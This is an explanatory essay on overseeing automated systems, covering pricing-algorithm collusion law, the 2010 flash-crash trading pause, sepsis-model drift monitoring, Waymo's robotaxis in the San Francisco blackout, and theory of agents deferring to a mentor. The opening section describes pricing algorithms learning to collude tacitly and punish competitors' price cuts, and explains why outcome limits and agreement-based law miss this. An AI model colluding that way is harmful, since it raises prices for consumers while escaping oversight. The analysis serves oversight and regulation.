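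In US federal courts, a plaintiff who alleges a price-fixing conspiracy generally has to present facts that exclude the possibility of independent action, according to *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Algorithms that learned to collude on their own did act independently.

California changed its antitrust law in October 2025 with a bill known as AB 325. The new rules, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, apply to a "common pricing algorithm". This means any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The definition is broad, and does not require the data to be secret. The prohibitions are narrower:

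| Situation | Does section 16729 prohibit it? |
|---|---|
| Competing firms agree to follow the prices that one program recommends | Yes, as part of a conspiracy |
| One firm coerces another into adopting the program's recommended price | Yes, even without an agreement |
| Competing firms use the same program, with no agreement or coercion | No |
| Each firm's own algorithm learns to punish the others' price cuts | No |

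An early draft would also have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but Morgan Lewis reports that lawmakers dropped this ban. Even this ban would not have covered Calvano's sellers, which used only prices that any customer could see. In *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law firm Paul, Weiss judges that firms with their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected.

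Language models make the boundary less clear. If two competing shops both ask the same commercial model for prices, a court might decide that they use a common algorithm. Even then, the shops would violate section 16729 only if there were also an agreement or coercion.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. A plaintiff under California law now needs to show only that a conspiracy is plausible, and no longer has to present facts that tend to exclude independent action. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. These changes could help uncover more hidden agreements, but they don't make independent learning by algorithms count as an agreement.

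Other recent measures also deal with shared software. RealPage sells a program that recommended rents to competing landlords. The US Justice Department's proposed settlement with the company, announced in November 2025, would restrict how the program may use landlords' nonpublic data. Smith mentions in *AB 325 and SB 763* that New York has a law on algorithmic recommendations for residential rents. Neither measure was written to address separately trained algorithms.

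US officials have signalled that ignorance will not count as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He argued that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This standard is hard to meet for a firm that sets prices with a language model, because even the developers of such models cannot fully explain their output.

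Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could order firms to hand over their algorithms and then test them in a simulated copy of the market. Investigators could force a price cut and watch for retaliation, which they cannot do with human managers. But the test could mislead, because their own results show that an algorithm that colludes with its usual competitor may price competitively against a new one, at least at first. Investigators would therefore also need the competitor's algorithm, in the state it had reached in the real market. Even if they found that the algorithms had learned to retaliate with price wars, they would have no clear offence to charge under a law that requires an agreement.

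### A five-second pause that needed no diagnosis

An overseer can sometimes stop a failure without understanding it. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%. Most of the fall took only minutes, and the index soon recovered much of the loss.

On 6 May, a fund manager was using a program to sell E-mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Drum (2010), in *What Caused Flash Crash*, puts the order at $4 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of recent trading and ignored price. That rule is sensible on a normal day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that day, fast-trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program sold faster into a falling market. It sold about 35,000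 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or roughly 1%, in about half a second.

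The software guards against a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If the waiting orders would carry the price outside a set range, the software suspends trading. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave buyers time to come back. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then rose.

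A recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, because the software reacts to extreme falls, and some of those would reverse anyway. CME Group made a better argument by comparing the E-mini with the equivalent investment on the stock market. The two moved almost in step until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling while the stock-market version, which had no such pause, kept falling steeply. CME was defending its own product, but slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, also show the rebound starting at the pause. This evidence still comes from only one event.

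The exchange could pause trading without anyone there knowing why prices were falling. Regulators took until 30 September, almost five months after the crash, to release their findings, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The pause didn't stop the program that had done so much of the selling. According to FOW, it kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising.

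### What limits on outcomes miss

The five-second pause is a type of circuit breaker, a safeguard that suspends trading after a large price move. US stock exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The designers choose an outcome to measure, a threshold and a response. They don't need to list the possible causes, so the same limit can catch a faulty program, a panic among human traders or something nobody has thought of. It can also catch a harmful action in a familiar market, which an out-of-distribution detector would miss, if the action moves the measured quantity far and fast enough.

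The pause takes effect only once the damage has started. The E-mini was at its lowest price of the day when the pause began, so people who had sold just before it got close to the day's worst price. A limit in one market may also leave another exposed. FOW reports that even as the E-mini steadied, a second shortage of buyers was beginning in the stock market, which had no equivalent five-second pause. A tighter threshold would trigger the pause earlier, but it would also interrupt more justified price changes.

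Pausing also has to be safe. Traders lose little by waiting five seconds, and most of what they need is still there afterwards. Pausing would be useless if inaction caused the harm.

This kind of limit is almost useless against collusion. Suppose that two sellers' algorithms gradually raised their prices from the competitive level of 1.47 to 1.78 over a year. Buyers would end up paying 21% more, but the average change would be about 0.05% a day, so a circuit breaker set to react to a 5% move in one day would never trigger. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the sudden movements after the algorithms had settled came when one of them cut its price and the other retaliated. A limit on sudden changes would therefore trigger during these price wars, when customers pay less.

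A limit on the price level, such as a cap, could counter slow increases. But whoever set it would need to know roughly what the price would be under competition. In the simulation, this price can be calculated from a formula. In a real market, costs and demand change all the time, and prices may be higher for reasons other than collusion. To distinguish collusion from these other causes in Germany, Assad and colleagues had to compare stations with and without competitors and work out which of them had bought the software. Their article appeared in 2024, seven years after the software became widely available.

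## Sepsis alerts when the pandemic changed the patients

In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed which patients were in the University of Michigan's hospital. The number of alerts from its sepsis warning software rose sharply, which gave nurses plenty of reason to complain. The hospital turned the alerts off within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

### A low threshold and a misleading fever

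Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection and the body's reaction to it damage the organs. Studies link early antibiotics to fewer deaths, so hospitals want to identify patients before they are obviously in danger.

The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 that reflects their percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

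A threshold this low produces many false alarms by design. Even if 6% of patients with a score of 6 develop sepsis, about 16 of every 17 alerts at that score are false. Such a threshold can be sensible if missing a case is much worse than checking a patient unnecessarily. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes another sepsis model that gave six false alerts for every true one and still missed 38% of cases. Nurses therefore expect some false alarms, and an unusual number of them signals a problem.

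COVID-19, like bacterial lung infections, often causes fever and shortness of breath. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the false alerts at Michigan to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose that 20 of every 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis, and a model learns to predict a 20% risk for such patients. If 200 COVID-19 patients then arrive with fevers but no bacterial sepsis, the true risk among feverish patients falls to 20 in 300, or about 7%, but the model still predicts 20%.

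### Nurses noticed, and a committee could act

The first sign of trouble at Michigan was the nurses' workload. They reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", in the words of the University of Michigan's account. In April 2020, the hospital's existing committee for governing clinical AI switched the alerts off. The nurses' reports later prompted the study that counted the alerts.

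The committee's chair co-wrote both that study and the 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues. The account that the failure was handled well therefore comes largely from people who handled it, though data from other hospitals support part of that account.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the model's scores at four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the weeks by the date of the first COVID-19 case and applied a threshold of 6 everywhere, with at most one alert per patient per day. The last column of the table is the population stability index (a measure of change explained below), calculated here from their counts.

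| Days since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged | Index, compared with days −21 to −15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% | – |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 0.002 |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 0.03 |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 0.10 |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 0.14 |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% to 21%. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, while smaller ones varied more.

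Cancelled operations explain part of the rise. Patients who come in for planned surgery are usually less ill than other patients, so without them a larger share of the remaining patients sets off an alert. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, which a fall in patient numbers cannot explain.

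Wong and colleagues provide good evidence that the burden of alerts grew at many hospitals, but they did not check whether the alerts were correct, so their study does not show how many of the additional ones were false. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or were moved to intensive care, so many of the flagged patients may well have been in danger. But even an accurate alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to it around bacterial sepsis.

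### Comparing whole groups of patients

Scoring how unusual each patient was would probably have revealed little, because hospitals often see patients with a fever and a cough. The pandemic changed how many of these patients there were and why they were ill. A hospital can detect that kind of distribution shift only by comparing groups of patients over time.

Monitoring can start with the model's inputs, such as patients' ages, temperatures and missing test results. These are available immediately, but a change in them may be harmless. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes testing for a change in the data first and, if there is one, testing whether the model performs worse.

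The hospital can also track the model's outputs, such as the share of patients flagged. The Michigan nurses were in effect monitoring outputs by hand. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists excessive alerts and frequent overrides by staff among the warning signs.

Measuring accuracy directly requires comparing predictions with outcomes, which take time to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model with an alarm based on accuracy. The alarm lagged by several steps when outcomes arrived a week late, and it never went off during the simulation when they were delayed by a month.

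Banks often check their credit models with the population stability index, which reduces a comparison of two groups to one number. The documentation of tnp-statistic-library, a software package, gives this formula, summed over bands of the model's score:

index = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

With just two bands, flagged and not flagged, the change from 9% to 21% gives:

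(0.21 − 0.09) × ln(0.21/0.09) + (0.79 − 0.91) × ln(0.79/0.91) ≈ 0.102 + 0.017 ≈ 0.12

A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change and anything higher as major change, though some users put the upper cut-off at 0.2. The unrounded counts give an index of only 0.10, so the increase that nurses at Michigan found untenable barely counts as moderate across the 24 hospitals. Using more bands can raise the index but not lower it, so the full range of scores might have shown the change more clearly.

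The cut-offs also do not depend on the number of patients. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of about (*k* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two groups. For the 24 hospitals this is about 0.0002, so an index of 0.10 is roughly 400 times that average.

A chart of the weekly share would have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the week of the first case, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. By days 7 to 13 it had reached 10.6%, before the total number of alerts rose.

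### How well shift detectors perform in tests

In small groups, the index can raise an alarm when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of daily batches of census records drawn from an unchanging population. With a cut-off of 0.2 and ten bands, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days when a batch had 50 records, and on fewer than two days when it had 200. This is because, by the formula above, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 with ten bands and 50 records. The same cut-off can therefore cause false alarms in a small ward and miss real changes in a large group of hospitals.

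In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting shifts in data, using pictures of digits and everyday objects. They altered some of the pictures, for example by adding noise or rotating them, and tested whether each method could distinguish the altered set from the original. The best method overall compared the outputs of an existing image classifier on the two sets. It detected 47% of shifts from 100 pictures and 79% from 10,000. It detected 54% of large shifts from only 20 pictures, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

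A detected shift need not be harmful. The method also detected a shift in the unaltered digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but the classifier still performed well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the most unusual examples and checking the model's accuracy on those, which takes far fewer labels than checking everything. In a hospital, doctors would review a small number of unusual cases.

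Outputs can also be compared in hospitals, but the result depends on the period chosen. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicted deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. They found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but a moving 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that reviewed its model once a year could have missed this shift, because it would have been averaged with the rest of the year's data.

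Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector found a shift, and they report that this raised its AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining may have helped, but a gain this large is hard to believe, because it would mean that the unchanged model had fallen to 0.56 or lower, when its AUROC had been between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they describe.

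A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) describes six test runs with models for diabetes and sepsis, in which the strictest threshold produced no false alarms. The average delay before a detection rose from 1.25 monitoring periods at the loosest threshold to 5.25 at the strictest. Every threshold missed the shift in two of the six runs.

Much of the change in a hospital is unrelated to new diseases. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, including a sepsis model. Over the sepsis model's first six months, its AUROC barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, but its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened. The calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in that period and later to 0.69. The model could still rank patients fairly well while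 giving them the wrong risks, which matters when an alert is triggered at a fixed score.

This decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, but confirming sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days. This supports monitoring the data supply as well as the patients, though the evidence comes from a single organisation and doesn't establish causation.

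### Why this failure was easy to catch

Conditions at Michigan made oversight easier. Every unnecessary alert reached a nurse, so a frequent error became obvious within weeks. The committee could switch the alerts off and later back on, and staff could still recognise and treat sepsis without the model. As with the five-second trading pause, nobody had to fully understand the error before acting.

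If the pandemic had instead lowered patients' scores, nurses would have received fewer alerts and had little reason to complain, but patients with sepsis would have gone unflagged. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, failed in this less noticeable way when it completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, as Finlayson and colleagues recount in the supplement to their letter.

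DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that even before the pandemic, in 2018 and 2019, Michigan's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found any that staff had not already flagged. Nurses could report excess alerts within weeks, but measuring the missed cases took a study of almost 40,000 hospital stays.

Slow changes are also hard to notice on a ward, because no single week stands out. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took an intensive-care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

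Switching a model off can also do harm. A meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. The studies covered many different systems, and the lower risk may have other causes. Michigan probably lost little by switching its model off. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Its predictions may have reflected what doctors already suspected. The committee's decision would have been harder if the model had been better or if fewer staff had been able to do without it.

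The Epic model also ran at hundreds of hospitals (MedCity News, 2021), so one new disease could disrupt its alerts at many of them at once, when staff had the least time to investigate. Switching off the alerts at Michigan did not affect the other hospitals, so each needed someone with the authority to act. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, suggests that this responsibility is often unclear.

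### What regulators expect once a model is in use

European Union law requires manufacturers of medical devices to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety for as long as it is in use. Parts of the EU's AI Act that do not apply yet will place a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. The act will also require hospitals that use these systems to monitor them and tell the provider about risks.

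In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but the law exempts some software that only supports a clinician's decision. For exempt software, a hospital committee like Michigan's may be the main check. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes to a model. Updates that follow the authorised plan do not need a new application, which makes it easier to retrain a model after a shift.

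Neither approach settles how a hospital should detect a shift early enough. Kopanitsa notes that regulators emphasise continued monitoring, but finds little guidance on how to detect and manage declining performance when outcomes arrive late or are incomplete. Reporting rules also leave a gap, because US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to, but can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. A hospital that switches off a faulty model before it hurts anyone may therefore have no duty to warn other hospitals that use it.

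## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout, and the limits of asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, waited at intersections for remote staff to confirm that they could cross. Deferral failed here because too many cars sent requests at once and blocked the road while they waited. A hospital, by contrast, can switch off sepsis alerts it no longer trusts and go on treating patients.

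### What Waymo's remote staff do

Nobody steers Waymo's cars remotely. According to Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff do not continuously watch the cars either. They respond when a car's software sends them a question, so a car that drives into a closed lane without noticing the closure gets no help. The software can use or reject their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only the Event Response Team, a US group that also handles crashes, could move a stopped car.

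In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days after the blackout, describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked well in smaller outages.

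### The blackout hour by hour

The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed for itself and for the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the electrical substation that caused the outage. A Waymo car is blocking traffic there, and they have to move it. |
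| About 3:00 | After power cuts at its own facilities, Waymo starts returning cars to the depot. City dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency services. |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers take longer. |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way. Staff first call the hotline at 5:28. |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a second fire. The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. |
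| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car that is blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later, the dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. Staff call again to ask when someone will come for the car in the ambulance's way. |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |

Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours of the blackout. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, but firefighters had already had to move one of its cars by hand.

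Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because empty cars still had to park or return to a depot, often through the same dark intersections. The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash worked better because suspended trades don't obstruct anyone.

### Stops, crossings and a delayed ambulance

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. Waymo counted 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes in which a car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve 62 cars, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), or at least 63, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). Both sources also mention over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is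 the number of stops, not cars.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is more than four crossings for each stop, even if every stop happened at a dark signal. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the true ratio of crossings to stops at dark signals is higher.

These figures suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. They are a much weaker measure of the harm, because one car in the wrong place can block a whole street, and a two-minute stop counts the same as one that lasts an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

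The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stopped Waymo car held up one public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The city's emergency line was already receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the power cut from those of the stranded cars. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but thinks the count is too low because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move, but the city has records of at least four such incidents.

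The hotline had also failed earlier, when the city needed it much less. On 8 June 2025, while San Francisco's emergency operations centre was active, the city sent robotaxi companies several messages to avoid an area. Over four hours, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The calls averaged almost eight minutes, compared with five minutes during the blackout. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

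### How many agents were on duty

Waymo says it had about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026. KQED reported 70 as the number of operators Waymo employs for its roughly 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports about 70 on duty, based on the company's answers to a US senator, and adds that about half work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

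So 70 is the number of people on duty, and the number employed must be several times higher. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays. The 70 include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 are free to answer routine questions.

The figure is also for February, not the day of the blackout. Republic World (2025) put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars in December. In February there was about one agent on duty for every 43 cars, although some of those cars would have been parked.

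### Why a well-staffed queue can fail

A simple queue shows how 70 agents can be plenty on one day and far too few on another. Apart from the 70 agents, the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that cars send 20 requests a minute and each takes two minutes to answer. The average number of busy agents is the arrival rate times the time per request:

20 × 2 = 40

If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents typically varies by about six (√40) in either direction. All 70 would be busy only about 0.001% of the time. A manager looking at such records might reasonably conclude that the company had too many agents.

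Now suppose a blackout produces 500 requests at once. The 70 agents can answer 35 a minute, so the last car waits about 14 minutes. If the usual 20 requests a minute also keep coming in, the backlog shrinks by only 15 a minute and takes 33 minutes to clear.

Even a small excess of requests can also cause long waits if it lasts. At 40 requests a minute, five more than the agents can handle, the queue reaches 300 after an hour and a new request waits almost nine minutes. Confusing scenes probably also take longer to judge. If each request takes four minutes, the agents can handle only 17.5 a minute, which is less than the ordinary load.

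More staff would help, but having enough for the worst minute is expensive. The requests are correlated, so they arrive together. To answer all 500 immediately, the company would need 500 agents, 460 more than it uses on an average day.

Poor sorting of requests can make the delays worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculates that inadequate systems for ranking and assigning requests may have contributed. He notes that some robotaxis in pictures from that day were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend two minutes advising a car that can't move until the one in front of it does.

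### When asking for help provably works

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse deferral mathematically. An agent faces *T* situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a payoff *μ* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product of the payoffs:

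*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T

Small risks therefore build up. An agent with a 0.01% risk at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, so an agent that collected 9,999 points out of 10,000 would be doing very well.

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as *T* grows. They also want the agent to ask for help at a share of steps that approaches zero, so that it eventually manages almost alone.

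The agent can learn only if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using advice from one situation in another changes the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a constant. They call this local generalization.

They prove that this assumption is not enough to solve the general problem. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero has a regret that approaches 1, which means it will almost surely cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty. Knowing all the situations in advance would not help.

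The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and *L* equal to 1, the agent has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess at about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong at about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, but after 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

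The outlook improves if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues show that both the regret and the rate of asking fall to zero under these conditions:

- Local generalization holds.
- The agent knows a class of policies (rules that assign an action to every situation) that includes the mentor's.
- That class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. With two possible actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers.
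- Situations arise with some randomness and do not concentrate too heavily on any small region. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, a stricter measure of flexibility, the Littlestone dimension, must be finite instead.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy's choice differs from the mentor's. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights, which keeps mistakes rare. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if none is close enough. This check limits the harm from each mistake.

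An agent can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on how often the agent asks for help over *T* steps falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for *n* = 1 is one step in ten over a million steps. With *n* = 10, it takes 10⁴² steps to reach the same rate. A real agent might ask less often than the bound allows, but describing a street takes far more than ten numbers.

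### Earning a reward, and managing without a mentor

A robotaxi could avoid every crash by never leaving the depot. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues therefore also require the agent to earn a high reward. In their setting, the agent's actions affect which situations come next, and nobody resets it after a mistake. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that gets permanently stuck falls further behind at every step.

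Under similar conditions, they prove that the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking for help both approach zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. The proof uses the fact that if an algorithm guarantees a total shortfall of at most *R* in avoiding catastrophe, across all the problems the theory covers, its total shortfall in reward is at most (*T* + 1) × *R*. The average shortfall in reward per step is then at most about *R*, which approaches zero as *T* grows.

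They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They also note that a mentor may not always be available.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor. In each situation, the agent either follows a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

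Some caution is essential in this model, because an agent that always acts in its first situation can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations has no safe way to find out whether acting would be worthwhile, so Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should always abstain.

Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar region. It abstains outside the boundary and acts inside it unless past results show that acting does harm. Its average loss compared with the best possible choices falls to zero if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

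### How the blackout broke the assumptions

In the models with a mentor, the answer arrives before anything else happens, and the agent loses nothing by waiting for it. The models also have only one agent, whereas each Waymo car shared its mentors with hundreds of others.

A low rate of asking does not prevent a queue either. Suppose that 829 cars each make 1,000 decisions in a day and send 500 requests in total. They ask in only 0.06% of cases, which would be excellent by the theory's standard. If all 500 requests arrive in the same minute, they still overwhelm the 70 human agents who answer them. The theorems limit how often an AI system asks over the long run, but a company also needs a limit on how many cars ask at once.

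The cars also had no safe way to wait. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining always earns a reward of 0, but a car that abstains in a traffic lane does more harm the longer it stays there, mostly to other people. The harm also depends on what other cars are doing, since several stopped cars can block a street that one would only partly obstruct.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definitions should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that simply pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3 of automation, where a person must be ready to take over. Waymo describes its cars as fully autonomous, which would normally put them in level 4.

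It is unclear whether the blackout was out of distribution for the cars. They had handled dark signals before and crossed thousands that day, but the number of dark signals was new. A detector that scored each intersection separately would probably have found little unusual, as would one that scored each feverish patient separately in the spring of 2020. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. SFMTA replied that widespread power failures and earthquakes will happen, whatever companies call them, and that regulators should require companies to plan for them. Both can be right, because the people who run a system can foresee a situation that is new to it.

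It is unclear whether the cars would have done better not to ask. A car that crosses at the wrong moment can kill someone immediately, but someone can also die because an ambulance arrives late. Weighing these risks requires knowing how often agents told cars not to cross, and neither Waymo's filing nor its blog post gives a figure. If agents almost always said yes, the checks prevented little and caused much of the delay. Waymo's decision to let its cars cross dark signals "more decisively" suggests that the company thinks they were asking too often.

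Cars could also have a fallback that doesn't depend on an answer. For example, they might request help before they reach the intersection, and pull over or turn onto another street if the expected wait is long. This would be harder in congested traffic, but a car has more options if it receives an estimate of a 20-minute wait before the stop line rather than after it.

### Waymo's changes

Waymo has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.

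The alert could have helped on 20 December, though perhaps not by much. Requests surged at about 5 p.m. and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55, so even an instant reaction would have saved less than an hour. The first lights had gone dark five hours before the surge, so an alert based on the number of dark signals that cars encountered might have given staff much more time.

Marking the region does more to address the cause, because it stops many cars from requesting help with the same problem. If it prevented 450 of the 500 requests in the queue example, agents could begin answering the remaining 50 immediately, as long as they weren't already busy. But this solution is specific to power cuts, so it is too narrow in the same way as KataGo's defences against ring attacks. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, gas leaks or crowds in the road. Smith points out that if a power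 cut also took down all wireless communications, the cars could not get any remote help.

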